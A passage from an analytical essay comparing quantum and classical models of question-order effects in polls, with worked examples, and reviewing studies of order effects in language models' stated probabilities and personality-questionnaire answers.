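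*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) fits both the baseball poll and the Clinton–Gore poll with the same model. A point on a sphere represents the state of the concept being judged, rather than anyone's belief about it. An elastic band stretched between the points for "yes" and "no" represents a question. The band breaks at a random place and pulls the point to one end. If the band is equally likely to break anywhere along its length, the answers have quantum probabilities, but the model also allows bands that are more likely to break in some places than in others. The model fits both polls exactly with one parameter left over, so the fit shouldn't be treated as a successful prediction. More troubling, the paper finds that the Clinton–Gore poll, the quantum model's best-known success,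 strongly violates other equalities that follow from the two-dimensional quantum model.

### One angle is not enough

In the simplest projective models, each answer is a single axis. Physicists call such models non-degenerate, and call a model degenerate if an answer can be a plane or something larger. With single axes, everyone who says yes to Clinton ends up on the same axis, whatever they believed before. The chance that they then say yes to Gore depends only on the angle between the two yes axes, and the angle is the same in the other direction. The "no" axes are at right angles to the "yes" axes, so the same number also governs a no followed by a no. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call the result the Grand Reciprocity equations:

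P(B yes | A yes) = P(A yes | B yes) = P(B no | A no) = P(A no | B no)

These four shares should therefore be equal in the Clinton–Gore poll, but they are 0.92, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.89. Any data that satisfy these equations also satisfy the QQ equality, but data can satisfy the QQ equality without satisfying these equations, as this poll does.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues compared the four shares in pairs for each of the 70 surveys and two laboratory experiments, with a strict correction for the six comparisons in each. At least one comparison failed in 65 of the 72 data sets, and the median number of failures was four. The other seven had no detectable order effect, so a classical table could describe them. The simplest quantum model therefore failed in every data set with a detectable order effect.

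This doesn't refute Wang and Busemeyer, whose general model allows answers of any dimension. *Towards a new quantum cognition model* (2016) also defends the simple models, arguing that the test combines many people's answers and so applies only to models of combined answers. This objection may have some force, because people may differ in their angles.

The equations would still hold despite such differences if we could average each conditional probability over everybody, as Boyer-Kassem and colleagues do when they extend their result. A poll can't give us that average, because the share who say yes to Gore after saying yes to Clinton can be measured only among people who said yes to Clinton.

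Suppose that half of a crowd is certain to say yes to Clinton and has the same axes for both men, so these people always say yes to Gore too. The other half is certain to say no to Clinton and has axes 45 degrees apart, so half of them then say no to Gore. Each person obeys the Grand Reciprocity equations, but the poll as a whole does not, because the probability of a yes after a yes is 1.00 and that of a no after a no is 0.50. The QQ equality still holds because it concerns totals over the whole crowd, and 25% of the crowd says yes to one man and no to the other in either order. The 65 failures therefore rule out a single angle that everyone shares, but not a crowd whose members each obey the equations with different angles.

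Mathematically, such a crowd is a model with extra dimensions, two for each kind of person. We cannot tell from a poll alone whether the added dimensions describe a richer state of mind or only differences between respondents. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues want anyone who adds dimensions to say what those dimensions represent. In physics, a symmetry usually explains why several states give the same result, and an experimenter can separate the states, for example with a magnetic field. The equivalent for opinions would be a set of more elementary questions, where each answer corresponds to a single dimension. The Grand Reciprocity equations should then hold for those questions.

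### Asking the same question again

*Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements: An Unsolved Problem* shows that conventional quantum measurement cannot describe people who show order effects but always repeat their first answer when an interviewer asks about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. The model predicts that some of them will reverse their answer about Clinton, and adding dimensions can't fix this.

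The reason takes only a few steps. The two routes to a yes to B leave P_B P_A S and P_B P_notA S, which add up to P_B S. If the respondent is certain to repeat the answer to A, the first of these must still lie in the "yes" subspace of A, and the second in the "no" subspace. Now project their sum onto "yes" to A. The first part stays as it is and the second vanishes, which leaves

P_A P_B S = P_B P_A S

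The squared length of the left side is the probability of answering yes to both questions when B comes first, and the squared length of the right side is the probability when A comes first. These are equal, and the same argument works for the other three answer pairs, so this respondent shows no order effect. The argument holds in any number of dimensions. It applies to each person separately, so a group in which everyone repeats their answers shows no order effect either.

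There is little evidence about whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgement and decision*, call the evidence very scant even for the same question asked twice in a row. Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, know of only one experiment with another question in between. Some participants changed their answers, but the experimenters had told them to reconsider, so researchers dispute what the result shows. People may also simply recall their earlier answers, which psychologists often try to prevent by putting filler items between repeated questions. The case against the projective model therefore rests more on common sense than on data. It is still a serious case, because the model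 implies that anyone whose answers depend on question order might also reverse an earlier answer.

### Repairs, and what they cost

A quantum instrument is a rule that gives the probability of each answer and the belief that follows it. In the projective model, one projection determines both. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) separates the two, so an answer can change the belief in ways other than projection.

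As Busemeyer and colleagues describe this model, each respondent starts with a definite yes or no on both questions and belongs to one of three types, called here steady, contrasting and conforming. Steady people keep their opinions. After answering one question, contrasting people change their opinion on the other if it matches that answer, and conforming people change it if it doesn't. Contrasting people therefore always give different answers to the two questions and conforming people always give the same answer to both, whichever question comes first, so q is zero. Everyone would also repeat their first answer if asked that question again, because only their opinion on the other question changes.

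Only a few people need to change their minds to produce the order effects in the Clinton–Gore poll, which were +5.3 points for Clinton and −9.5 for Gore when each came second. Suppose that 7.4% of respondents are conforming people who trust only Gore, 2.1% are contrasting people who trust both men, and the rest are steady. When Clinton comes second, he gains the first group and loses the second, for a net gain of 5.3 points. When Gore comes second, he loses both groups, or 9.5 points.

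This model solves the problem of repeated answers, but it no longer requires people to be undecided until someone asks. Busemeyer and colleagues note that its operations only exchange one definite state for another and never produce a superposition of beliefs. A belief can start in superposition, but the predictions are then the same as for a crowd of people with definite opinions. Fuyama and colleagues accept this consequence. In their terms, the two questions commute and only the changes of belief do not, so a person can have consistent opinions on both questions and still show an order effect.

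Ozawa and Khrennikov's model is also harder to refute. Its two opinions and three types of people make 12 groups, whose sizes give 11 free numbers to match the six from a poll. Choosing these sizes can reproduce any two tables for which q is zero. For example, suppose everyone says yes to both questions when A comes first and no to both when B comes first. This can't happen in the projective model, where asking A doesn't change the belief of someone certain to say yes to it, so they should answer B as if it had come first. In Ozawa and Khrennikov's model, everyone could be a conforming person who starts with a yes to A and a no to B. The model makes q zero because its rules treat the two questions the same way. If contrasting people changed their opinion only after hearing question A, q would no longer have to be zero, and the result would still be a quantum instrument.

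General instruments can reproduce any two tables of results from a two-question poll, one for each question order. If each person carries a pair of answers for each order and a mental note of which question came first, an instrument can read the note and give the matching answer. The 70 surveys were therefore a test of the projective model, which passed, but not of the general framework.

Fuyama and colleagues describe this freedom using sharp and unsharp measurements. In a sharp measurement, "yes" and "no" correspond to subspaces at right angles, as in the projective model. An unsharp measurement adds a kind of error, so repeating a question immediately may give a different answer. They think unsharp measurements may suit quick perceptual judgments, whereas considered answers call for sharp, repeatable measurements that change beliefs in a non-projective way. Unsharp measurements and sharp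 non-projective ones can both violate the QQ equality. They cite a study of how people perceive literature whose data violated it. That study is evidence against the projective model, at least for such judgments, but the wider theory can accommodate its results as easily as those of the 70 surveys.

Busemeyer and colleagues compare two memory models, which keep non-commuting questions but add a record of earlier answers. In the older model, everyone answers each question by projection the first time, so the QQ equality still holds. When a question is repeated, some people judge it afresh and others copy their earlier answer. In the newer model, a person who has a record of an answer always repeats it. Both models allow someone to remember saying yes while now having doubts, which seems realistic. But as published, the newer model gives beliefs only two dimensions, with one axis per answer,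 so it must satisfy the Grand Reciprocity equations and can't fit the Clinton–Gore poll without more dimensions.

An experiment that repeated the first question without telling people to reconsider would help choose between these models. If some people changed their answers, the newer memory model would be wrong, as would Ozawa and Khrennikov's unless they added new types of people. The older memory model could fit this result if the share of people who copy were adjusted, but it would still have to satisfy the QQ equality for the first two answers.

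## Can Bayesian updating or another classical model produce the same pattern?

Whether classical models can satisfy the QQ equality depends on what "classical" means, and discussions of order effects often run several meanings together.

### What "classical" can mean

The narrowest kind of classical model is Bayesian updating on one fixed joint distribution, like the invented table of 100 people with settled opinions about Clinton and Gore. It allows no order effects, so it can't describe both halves of the Gallup poll.

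A Bayesian model can also treat being asked a question as an event that can affect beliefs. A question about Clinton may make people think harder about the White House, and their beliefs about Gore may change as a result. Someone who has just heard the Clinton question can therefore hold different beliefs about Gore from someone who hasn't, without violating Bayes' rule, so models of this kind allow order effects.

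In the widest sense, a classical probability model can assign a probability to every possible interview transcript, as long as the probabilities sum to 1. A yes to Clinton followed by a yes to Gore is one transcript, and the same answers in the reverse order are another. No law of probability relates the probabilities of these two transcripts, so this kind of model can produce any order effect.

A language model defines a classical probability distribution over whole transcripts, because multiplying its next-token probabilities gives the probability of a transcript. If a coin toss decides which question comes first, one such distribution covers both orders. Classical probability can therefore produce any order effect that a language model shows. If the model's answers also satisfy the QQ equality, a classical mechanism has produced that result too.

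If a model's answers change with the order of the questions, no single table of beliefs, read out unchanged in both orders, can account for them. This constrains the model's beliefs but doesn't rule out a classical explanation. Quantum probability might still be the shortest accurate description of the answers.

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* describes order effects as violations of "classical commutativity", the rule that P(A∩B) equals P(B∩A). But it defines P(A∩B) as the probability of one answer followed by another, so the two sides refer to different transcripts, and classical probability has no rule that makes their probabilities equal.

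### Why Bayesian and Markov models need not satisfy the equality

Wang and Busemeyer accept that a Bayesian model can produce order effects if it adds two events, "A came before B" and "B came before A", with a separate table of answer probabilities for each. They object that such a model gives no reason to expect the answers to A and B to differ equally often in both orders.

They make a similar argument about Markov models, in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the present state. The state can include a memory of earlier answers, so order effects are possible. But the chance of moving from a yes on A to a yes on B need not equal the chance of moving the other way. In the quantum model, the chance of moving between two belief arrows is the same in both directions, and this symmetry leads to the QQ equality.

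A Markov model can break the equality. Suppose people switch from yes to no with probability 0.2 between the two questions, and from no to yes with probability 0.4, whichever question comes first. If 50% say yes to A when it comes first, the two answers differ with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. If 70% say yes to B when it comes first, the answers differ with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26, so q is 4 percentage points.

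This kind of model has four switching rates, one for each first answer in each order. Kang works out that if these rates stay fixed while the shares of first answers vary, the model satisfies the equality (q = 0) across a range of those shares only if all four rates are equal.

The two-dimensional quantum model also requires equal switching rates, so a classical model can reproduce its results. In the 45-degree example, every switching rate is 0.5, so a respondent who answers the first question sincerely and tosses a coin for the second would give exactly the same results. This is a poor theory of public opinion, but it satisfies the QQ equality without quantum probability. The classical model also allows any share of yes answers to each question when it is asked first, while the limit on the interference term restricts those shares in the quantum model.

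A believable classical account of answering questions might still imply the equality, and several psychologists have tried to supply one.

### Asking as a small experiment

*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (Moreira and de Barros, 2021) proposes that answering a question is a kind of mini-experiment on oneself. Respondents start with a joint probability for both questions that they haven't yet examined. The Clinton question makes them reflect, and the result changes their beliefs about both men.

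In the calculation, one multiplies every cell with a yes to Clinton by the prior probability of that yes, multiplies every cell with a no by the probability of a no, and rescales the total to 1. Moreira and de Barros take a respondent who starts at 40% for Clinton and 70% for Gore. Suppose the probability of yes to both is 0.36, which is more than the 0.28 that independent opinions would give. The Clinton question then lowers Gore from 0.70 to 0.67:

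P(Gore, asked second) = (0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.34) / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.348 / 0.52 ≈ 0.67

In the other order, the Gore question raises Clinton from 0.40 to about 0.46. The two men move closer together, as they did in the Gallup poll. Rearranging the published formula shows where the directions come from:

effect on B = (2 × P(A) − 1) × [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / [P(A)² + P(not A)²]

Asking the first question doesn't change the share who answer yes to the second if the two opinions are independent, or if P(A), the share who would answer yes to the first, is exactly one half. If the opinions are positively correlated, asking the first question raises the share who answer yes to the second when P(A) is above one half and lowers it when P(A) is below one half.

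The model has trouble accounting for the actual poll. Among respondents with definite answers, 53.5% said yes to Clinton when he came first, and people who trusted Clinton were more likely to trust Gore. With these shares, the model predicts that Gore gains slightly from coming second, but he lost 9.5 points. The prediction could change if respondents had different priors, because those who doubted Clinton might also be those whose opinions of the two men were most closely linked. Moreira and de Barros leave the comparison with data to future work.

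The model doesn't generally satisfy the QQ equality. It does if P(A) equals P(B), if they add up to 1, or if the opinions are independent, in which case there are no order effects. But the violations can be small. In the example with 40% and 70%, the published formula gives an imbalance of 1.6 percentage points, and a poll with 450 people in each order could easily miss an imbalance three times that size. Approximate agreement with the equality is therefore weak evidence against this model.

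I find the label "Bayesian" harder to defend than the arithmetic would suggest.

The respondent uses a belief as evidence for itself, and so counts the same information twice. Someone who updates coherently and knows that the Clinton question is coming can't expect it to lower their figure for Gore from 0.70 to 0.67, because they would already hold the lower figure. The model is classical and uses the form of Bayes' rule, but it describes a systematic departure from rational updating.

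This model makes a prediction that could distinguish it from the quantum model. Each time the Clinton question comes up again, the respondent reflects again, and the answers gradually settle. One round of reflection already lowers the chance of a yes to Clinton from 0.40 to 0.31. In the two-dimensional quantum model, that chance depends only on the latest answer about Gore, however many rounds came before.

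### Noise, priming and second thoughts

Random error alone can look like an interference term when people state probabilities as numbers. The probability theory plus noise model assumes that people estimate the probability of an event A by sampling memories and counting those that fit A, but misread each memory with some probability d. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d, so the errors pull estimates toward one half on average.

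Suppose a true probability of 0.50 divides into parts of 0.45 and 0.05, and d is 0.1. The average estimates are 0.50 for the whole, but 0.46 and 0.14 for the parts, which add up to 0.60. The law of total probability seems to fail by 0.10, although the only errors are in counting.

Costello and Watts (2016), in *A test of two models of probability judgment*, checked this with 68 people who estimated the chances of nine pairs of weather events in Ireland. For every pair, the parts added up to more than the whole, by 0.20 to 0.43 for one event and 0.16 to 0.39 for the other. The quantum model they tested allows such a gap only for the event in each pair that people consider second. The results favour the noise explanation, although gaps this large would require people to misread roughly a quarter of their memories.

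Noise of this kind ignores order, so it can't explain the Gallup poll. Costello and Watts (2018), in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, add priming. Memories that someone counted as a yes to the first question stay active, and the next sample is more likely to include them. If s is the chance of drawing a primed memory, the effect on the second question is

order effect = s × (1 − 2d)² × [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)]

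If a yes to one question makes a yes to the other more likely, asking one first should raise the share of yes answers to the other. The quantum model does not predict this direction, because θ comes from the order effects themselves. Across the 72 data sets that Wang, Solloway and colleagues used, Costello and Watts found a correlation of 0.41 between the order effect and a measure of how closely the answers went together. In the 17 surveys with the largest order effects, the correlation was 0.71.

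The correlation is encouraging, but some of it may be built in, because both of the quantities compared depend on the share of respondents who said yes to both questions. The formula is also the same for A and B, so the shares saying yes to each must move by the same amount in the same direction. That roughly fits the poll on racial dislike, where the shares rose by 12.3 and 9.9 points, but not the Clinton and Gore poll, where they moved in opposite directions. Differences between respondents can't explain this mismatch, because if the two effects are equal for each person, they are also equal on average.

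The derivation of the QQ equality has a gap as well. Suppose that 50% say yes to A when it comes first, 70% say yes to B when it comes first, and priming adds 5 percentage points. The formula then gives 75% yes to B when it comes second. Costello and Watts apply the same reasoning to the "no" answers to calculate how often people say no to both questions, which gives 35% no to B. The two shares for B therefore total 110% instead of 100%. If the "no" share is set to 25% and the two answers are treated as independent, q is 2 points rather than the zero the equality requires.

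A different reading fixes this problem. Priming raises the chance of a yes to B to 75% after a yes to A, and lowers it to 65% after a no. The answers then agree 55% of the time in both orders, so the equality holds exactly. But the overall effect on B is now 5 points multiplied by 2 × P(A) − 1, which is zero in this example, and Costello and Watts correlated a different quantity with the surveys. Priming can therefore satisfy the equality in a consistent classical model, but their evidence about the direction of order effects doesn't apply to that model.

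Second thoughts may also cause interference. In *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models*, Fisher, Houpt and colleagues model an experiment in which people saw a face and chose to attack or withdraw. Some people first had to classify the face as good or bad. For faces whose features suggested "bad", the attack rate was 4 percentage points higher without this step than with it, which violates the law of total probability.

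Fisher and colleagues' classical model is a tree of choices in which people classify the face, silently if nobody asks, and then keep or reverse that classification before deciding whether to attack. The model produces interference if stating an unexpected "good" classification makes people surer of it, so that they reverse it less often and attack less. Fisher and colleagues justify this assumption with attack rates from the same experiment, so it isn't an independent prediction. Their model and a rival quantum model can each produce 27 of the 81 possible patterns of interference. The quantum model is less flexible because more of its settings produce the same few patterns.

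### Copying the first answer

The simplest classical explanation for the QQ equality is answer repetition. In *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) developed a class of repeat-choice models in response to a challenge from Wang, Solloway and colleagues to find a suitable classical account. They report that these models either imply the equality or make it very likely before any data are considered, and describe the survey data about as well as the quantum model does.

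Kang gives a version simple enough to check by hand. With probability k, the respondent copies the first answer. Otherwise, the respondent answers the second question as if it had come first. Suppose k is 0.3 and the shares are 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B when each is asked first.

P(A, asked second) = 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.56

P(B, asked second) = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.64

The gap between the questions shrinks from 20 points to 8. The two answers differ only if the respondent does not copy the first answer and then gives a different one, which has probability 0.7 × (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.70) = 0.35. Swapping A and B does not change this probability.

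| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Yes to A only | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Yes to B only | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| No to both | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| **Disagreement** | **0.350** | **0.350** |

There is a clear order effect, and q is exactly zero for any copying rate and any first-asked shares. Satisfying the QQ equality is therefore not enough to show that a process is quantum.

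This model differs from the two-dimensional quantum model in its switching rates. When A comes first, respondents who said yes to A switch to no with probability 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, and those who said no switch to yes with probability 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49. In the two-dimensional quantum model these rates must be equal, as the Grand Reciprocity equations that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested also require.

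Larger quantum models can match the table, however. Suppose 84% of people have settled opinions, with 36.5% of the whole group saying yes to both questions, 9.5% to A only, 21.5% to B only and 16.5% to neither. The other 16% have a belief arrow 60 degrees from the yes axis for A and 30 degrees from the yes axis for B, and the two axes are 30 degrees apart. They say yes to A with probability 0.25 and to B with probability 0.75 when that question comes first, and their second answer differs from their first with probability 0.25. Adding the two groups together gives every number in the table.

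This is a projective quantum model with six dimensions, four for the settled opinions and two for the arrow. Ozawa and Khrennikov's model can also reproduce the table, because it can match any pair of tables for which q is zero. So unequal switching rates are evidence against the simplest quantum model, but not against quantum models in general.

### When copying is uneven

Repetition satisfies the equality only if the copying is symmetric. If people copy a yes at a different rate from a no, but do so equally in both orders, Kang's formula is

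q = (k after no − k after yes) × (P(A) − P(B))

With the same first-asked shares, copying a yes half the time and a no one time in ten gives q = (0.1 − 0.5) × (0.50 − 0.70) = 0.08. If the two first-asked shares are equal, q is zero even when yes and no are copied at different rates.

If copying depends on which question came first but not on the answer, the formula is

q = (k when B is first − k when A is first) × [P(A) × P(not B) + P(not A) × P(B)]

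The expression in square brackets is the disagreement that independent answers would produce, here 0.50. Copying rates of 0.4 with A first and 0.2 with B first give q = −0.10. A single violation could come from either kind of copying, but the formulas predict how violations should vary from one pair of questions to another.

Anchoring, the pull of an earlier answer on a later one, faces a similar condition. Kang reports that Wang, Solloway and colleagues showed that an anchoring-and-adjustment model satisfies the equality only if the biases in the two orders are equal. Anchoring doesn't require equal biases, and a question people feel strongly about might pull harder than one they don't. A classical modeller has to assume that the two biases are equal, whereas the projective model implies the equality without such an assumption.

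### Does repetition fit what people do?

Under symmetric repetition, the effect on B is k × (P(A) − P(B)), so order effects should also grow in proportion to the gap between the first-asked shares. Kang reports that Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested this on their human data and found a correlation of only 0.04. If everyone copied at about the same rate, that would be strong evidence against the model.

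Kellen and colleagues reply that the test relies on combined answers and treats respondents as alike, which can lead researchers to reject a correct classical model. Suppose that half the people have a 60% chance of saying yes to either question and copy 60% of the time. The other half have a 40% chance for A and an 80% chance for B, and never copy. The average chance of a yes is 50% for A and 70% for B, and the average copying rate is 0.3, as in the worked example. But there is no order effect, because the only people who copy are equally likely to say yes to either question.

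This is a good reply to the low correlation, but symmetric copying still can't explain every poll. The effects on A and B are equal and opposite for each person, so they must also be equal and opposite for any group with the same mix of people in both orders. The effects for Clinton and Gore, +5.3 and −9.5 points, are compatible with that, given sampling error. But in the poll on racial dislike, both shares rose by about 10 points or more, which no mixture of symmetric copiers could produce.

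Uneven copying could produce the same pattern. The racial-dislike poll fits reasonably well if people copied a yes about 85% of the time and a no about 39% of the time. The first-asked shares were only 4.5 points apart, so the formula gives an imbalance of 2 points, which is within sampling error of the observed −1.9. But the same copying rates would produce an imbalance of about 10 points for Clinton and Gore, whose shares were much further apart, and the observed figure was −0.3. A repetition model can fit both polls only if copying rates differ between topics. The projective model predicts that q is zero in both, which gives it an advantage over this simple form of repetition.

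It is also harder to appeal to differences between respondents when the respondent is a language model. As Kang points out, sampling one model many times makes its answers vary, but it doesn't create a population of different people. If a single model with a fixed prompt copies symmetrically and at a steady rate, its two order effects should be equal and opposite for every pair of questions, and proportional to the gap between the first-asked probabilities.

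## Do language models' probability reports depend on the order of questions?

Testing the repetition model's predictions for a single language model requires asking it the same questions in different orders. The most direct evidence on stated probabilities comes from Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. They mainly wanted to know whether models condemn people for a statistical inference that the models make themselves, so they first had the models make the inference, varying the order of the questions.

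### Likelihoods first or last

Vitali and Banaji described a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models then gave three kinds of answer as percentages. The prior was the chance that the man was the doctor. For the posterior, the models judged again who was the doctor after being told that the man (or, in half of the sessions, the woman) had recently performed surgery. The likelihoods were the percentages of U.S. doctors and of U.S. nurses of that person's sex who perform surgery.

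Vitali and Banaji ran 420 sessions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025 version) and 420 with GPT-4o (August 2024 version), and compared them with 294 people from a 2019 experiment. Both models are several generations old. Each session was one conversation, with all earlier answers in the context. The likelihood questions came before the other two in half of the sessions and after them in the other half. The likelihood questions contain no new facts about the two people, so any change they cause in the other answers is a question-order effect.

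The table gives the average answers. The posterior is the chance that the person who performed surgery is the doctor.

| | Prior, likelihoods first | Prior, likelihoods last | Posterior, likelihoods first | Posterior, likelihoods last | Effect size r for the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
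| **People** | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

Question order had a larger effect size (r) for the models than for people, but it moved people's posteriors by 10 points and the models' by only 3. This is possible because r measures how consistently answers in one order are higher than answers in the other, not how much higher they are. It is the chance that a random session from one order gives a higher number than a random session from the other, minus the chance that it gives a lower one. (The table omits the sign.) All 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 1.00 when the likelihoods came first, and 155 of 210 (74%) were lower when the likelihoods came last, which gives an r of 0.74. People's answers varied much more, so their answers in the two orders overlapped even though the averages were further apart.

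Differences in percentage points can also mislead, because probabilities near 1 can't rise much further. GPT-4o's average posterior odds were about 16 to 1 with likelihoods first and 32 to 1 with likelihoods last, while people's were about 3.3 to 1 and 6.7 to 1. Asking for likelihoods first roughly halved the odds in both cases, so this scenario gives little reason to conclude that GPT-4o is more sensitive to order than people are.

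### Is the model only agreeing with itself?

Claude answered in every session that 0% of nurses perform surgery, and GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of them. Only 35% of people did. This answer settles the posterior. Claude's average prior for the sessions about a man was 0.65, and it estimated on average that 27% of male doctors perform surgery. By Bayes' rule,

P(doctor | surgery) = 0.65 × 0.27 / (0.65 × 0.27 + 0.35 × 0) = 1

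If nurses never perform surgery, the person who performed it must be the doctor, whatever the prior. If the probability that a nurse performs surgery were 1% instead of 0%, the posterior probability that the person is the doctor would be 0.98.

Claude's order effect may therefore arise because it makes later answers consistent with earlier ones. When its likelihood of "0%" was already in the conversation, Claude gave the posterior that follows from it, 1.00. When asked for the posterior first, Claude usually gave a value slightly below 1.00 and then a likelihood of 0%, which narrowly violates Bayes' rule. A researcher could test this explanation by replacing Claude's 0% with 2% in the conversation. If Claude follows its earlier answers, the posterior should fall from 1.00 to about 0.97.

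People's answers also moved in the direction that consistency would suggest. Across both orders, their own priors and likelihoods implied an average posterior of 0.80, because many thought that some nurses perform surgery. They reported 0.77 when they had just estimated the likelihoods and 0.87 when they had not.

GPT-4o's answer, by contrast, moved away from the posterior its likelihoods implied. That posterior was 1.00, but its answer fell from 0.97 to 0.94 when the likelihoods came first. GPT-4o refused to estimate likelihoods at the start of a conversation, so Vitali and Banaji told it not to worry about sources and to give its best guess. They added this instruction only when the likelihoods came first, so it may partly explain the lower answer.

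Consistency can't explain the shift in the priors either, because the share of nurses who perform surgery has no bearing on whether the man or the woman is more likely to be the doctor. Claude's median prior was 0.50 when that question came first and 0.71 when it came after the likelihoods. Perhaps asking for national percentages makes a statistical answer more likely, whereas a bare question about a man and a woman tends to produce an even-handed 50%. This order effect is more convincing than the one on Claude's posterior because it is larger, averaging 13 points, and occurs in the middle of the scale, where a small change in confidence can't be mistaken for a large one.

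### Pilots and flight attendants

In a second scenario, Vitali and Banaji replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, and surgery with a call to air traffic control. They ran 840 sessions per model and used answers from 348 people. The table gives median answers, with the effect size r in brackets.

| | Prior, likelihoods first / last | Posterior, likelihoods first / last |
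|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 0.93 / 0.95 (0.13) | 1.00 / 0.95 (0.89) |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.95 / 0.80 (0.89) | 1.00 / 0.95 (0.99) |
| **People** | 0.80 / 0.80 (0.12) | 0.90 / 0.90 (0.01) |

The models again put the share of flight attendants who talk to air traffic control at zero in nearly every session. This time both models' posteriors rose to 1.00 when the likelihoods came first, as expected if their answers are consistent. Since GPT-4o moved in the expected direction, the instruction to guess looks like a plausible cause of its odd result in the surgery scenario.

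People showed no detectable order effect here, and Vitali and Banaji describe the models as "uniquely" dependent on context. That description fits the pilots but not the surgery scenario, where people's priors and posteriors both shifted.

The large shift in the priors also appeared in a different model in this scenario. GPT-4o's median prior, which had hardly moved in the surgery scenario, rose by 15 points when the likelihoods came first, while Claude's barely changed. A single number for each model's sensitivity to order would therefore fit these results badly, and any theory of the effects has to account for the questions as well as the model.

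Vitali and Banaji treated these comparisons as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of tests, but this hardly matters for the larger effects, which are clear. A more serious limit is that running one prompt hundreds of times gives a precise estimate of the order effect for that wording, but can't show what the effect would be with different wording. The study also used only two scenarios, both about sex and occupation, which limits how far the results generalize.

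### Order in a personality questionnaire

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave models a personality questionnaire of 120 statements, such as "Love to daydream". The models rated each statement on a five-step scale from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", and the researchers averaged the ratings into scores for five traits, such as openness and extraversion. They kept all earlier questions and answers in the conversation and tried three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits.

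The trait scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed much the same in all three orders, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when statements about the same trait were grouped together. Random sampling is an unlikely cause, because these two models gave identical answers when Sandhan and colleagues repeated the questionnaire unchanged. All four models are now old, and the comparison is presented as a chart of trait scores, which can't be put on the same scale as Vitali and Banaji's effect sizes.

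The GPT models' trait scores were stable across question orders, but their individual answers may still have changed. Each score averages the ratings of about 24 statements, so a higher rating for one can cancel a lower rating for another.

Sandhan and colleagues also tested how far the models depended on their earlier answers. They rewrote the conversation so that the model appeared to have chosen the neutral middle option every time. The models normally chose that option only two or three times in 120. With the false history, the GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. (They may have copied the opinion or just the letter beside it.)

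The two models that were more sensitive to order also followed their earlier answers most closely, though with only four models, that could be a coincidence. The experiment changes the earlier answers while keeping the questions the same, so it separates the effect of an earlier answer from the effect of the earlier question, which Vitali and Banaji's design does not. At least in these models, an earlier answer can influence a later one beyond the reminder that the earlier question provides.

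### Together or one at a time

Researchers can also compare asking all the questionnaire's questions in one conversation (joint elicitation) with asking each in its own conversation (separate elicitation). This comes closer to measuring an interference term than shuffling the statements does, because a question asked alone has no others before it, whereas nearly every statement in a shuffled questionnaire follows others.

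The models rank differently on this comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers changed most between the two settings, followed by those of GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini-1.5-Flash. The GPT models' trait scores therefore depended heavily on whether there was a conversation but very little on its order. Testing only the order of the 120 statements would have made these models look robust and missed most of the effect of context.

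Asking the questions together also made some answers more consistent. Sandhan and colleagues ran the questionnaire three times, wording the answer options differently each time. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs for 12% of the statements when each was presented separately, and for 70% when they were presented in one conversation. The researchers attribute this to in-context learning, in which earlier questions and answers serve as examples for later ones.

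More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. To test accuracy, Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had already rated. Asking the questions in a single conversation brought the scores slightly closer to the human ratings. The average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 8.21 for random answers. This is a modest reason to use a single conversation for role-play, but it doesn't show which setting better measures a model's beliefs about matters of fact.

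Researchers who use models to label documents also choose between asking for one label and asking for several at once. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) treat these as different kinds of measurement and warn that confusing them makes the labels more fragile. Minor design changes moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points in their demonstrations. That range covers changes in wording, context and model, so it doesn't show how much asking for several labels at once contributes. But shifts of that size could easily hide an order effect of a few points, so a researcher testing for one has to keep everything except the order the same.

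### When the evidence changes places

Two further studies concern evidence order, which should make no difference to a Bayesian once all the facts are in.

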